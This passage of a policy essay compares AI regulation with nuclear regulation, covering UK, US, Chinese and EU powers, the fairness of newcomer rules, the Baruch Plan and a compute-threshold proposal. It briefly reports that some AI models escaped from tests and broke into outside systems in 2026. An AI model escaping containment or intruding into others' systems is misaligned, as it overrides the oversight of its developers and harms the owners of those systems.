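| United Kingdom | None | The AI Security Institute, with developers' cooperation | No AI regulator with a general power |

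A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need the state's permission to train or release a model. The US federal institute that tests AI models also promotes American AI abroad, so like the AEC it has both a safety role and a promotional one, but it cannot refuse a permit as the AEC could.

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service. But the assessments have largely concerned what chatbots say, including about politics, and the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. A model could therefore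 escape from a test, as American models did in 2026, before it had to meet these requirements.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the strongest powers over models already on the market. It can evaluate models, fine their providers, and require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the law, much as countries often give existing nuclear plants time to meet new standards. The Commission's AI Office belongs to a directorate that also funds computing centres and encourages businesses to use AI. The office has far greater legal powers than the British and American institutes, but NISA's history is a reason to separate it from that directorate.

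Ordinary laws can sometimes restrict a model in countries, such as Britain, where no AI regulator can stop its release. Italy's data protection authority, for example, made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023. But a privacy regulator can act only on privacy grounds, and it usually learns about a model when the public does.

### The fairness objection

A rule that applied only to newcomers would require them to have a regulator, which the leaders lack. If a newcomer needed two years to build one, a leading developer abroad could finish eight 90-day training runs on a single cluster in that time. The newcomer would fall several generations behind, while the leader trained more dangerous models with no regulator able to stop it.

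The rule would also not address most of the danger. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 belonged to leading American developers, so requiring the UAE or Brazil to set up a regulator first would not have prevented any of those incidents.

Those in the lead might even welcome such a rule because it slows their competitors. The Soviet Union suspected this of America's Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections and controls were working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing ones destroyed first. The American sequence would have left the United States as the only country with the bomb while everyone else accepted controls.

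Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose study Hatz reviews, also attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to Cold War tensions, secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics, so a fairer plan might have failed too. The comparison is also limited because the plan would have transferred dangerous nuclear work to an international body, while the newcomer rule lets each state keep its own programme. Even so, a government that suspects that a safety rule protects its rivals has little reason to follow it honestly, and compliance with AI rules is hard to check from outside.

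Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. That treaty was also unequal, since it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a bomb before 1967, yet nearly every other country accepted it. Unequal rules can therefore last, but in this case both superpowers wanted them. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

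### What the pioneers' failures justify

One reply to the fairness objection is that the nuclear rule came from the pioneers' own mistakes, and that this origin does not make it bad advice. The conflict inside the AEC was plain by 1974. The IAEA's safety advisers concluded in 1992 that the Soviet regulator had been too weak before Chernobyl, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety two years later. A newcomer's citizens also need protection from a badly run project at home, regardless of what the United States or Japan once did.

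The charge of hypocrisy is easier to answer in nuclear power than in AI. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires old and new nuclear states alike to separate regulation from promotion, and only the timetable in the IAEA's Milestones guidance is specific to newcomers. The United States had already had a separate regulator for 32 years when the IAEA published that timetable. In AI, most of the leading states would be recommending an institution they have not tried.

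Latecomers can also adopt the rule more easily. The AEC had to write standards for a technology that nobody understood well, while the UAE could copy mature ones. A state with no developers to oppose it can create a regulator with one clear duty and avoid dividing an old agency later, as the United States did with the AEC and Türkiye with TAEK. This advantage is smaller in AI, where there are few tested rules to copy and no earlier review of a new frontier model. If the leading states want newcomers to wait, they could at least pay for training and share their test methods, since their own developers create much of the risk.

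The most complete answer is to apply the rule to every state above a capability line. Any state whose developers planned a training run above, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP would need a body that could inspect the site and halt the run. A capability line would apply regardless of when a state reached it, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off, which gave five countries a permanent privilege. The United States and China would have to comply first, and most newcomers could use and adapt smaller models without a full licensing authority.

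Leaders already above the line would need a transition. They could keep using their existing models but start no larger training run after an agreed date until their regulator was ready. They would probably resist even this, because a rival that ignored the date could overtake them. Outsiders also could not easily force the United States to comply, because it controls much of the chip supply that would be used to pressure anyone else.

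No foreign government forced the United States to split the AEC either. Congress acted after years of lawsuits, contested hearings and public distrust had slowed licensing, and after the nuclear industry's supporters had also come to want a separate regulator. AI developers have less reason to want one while they can release models without a licence. That could change if customers, insurers or courts demanded an independent judgement of a model's safety.
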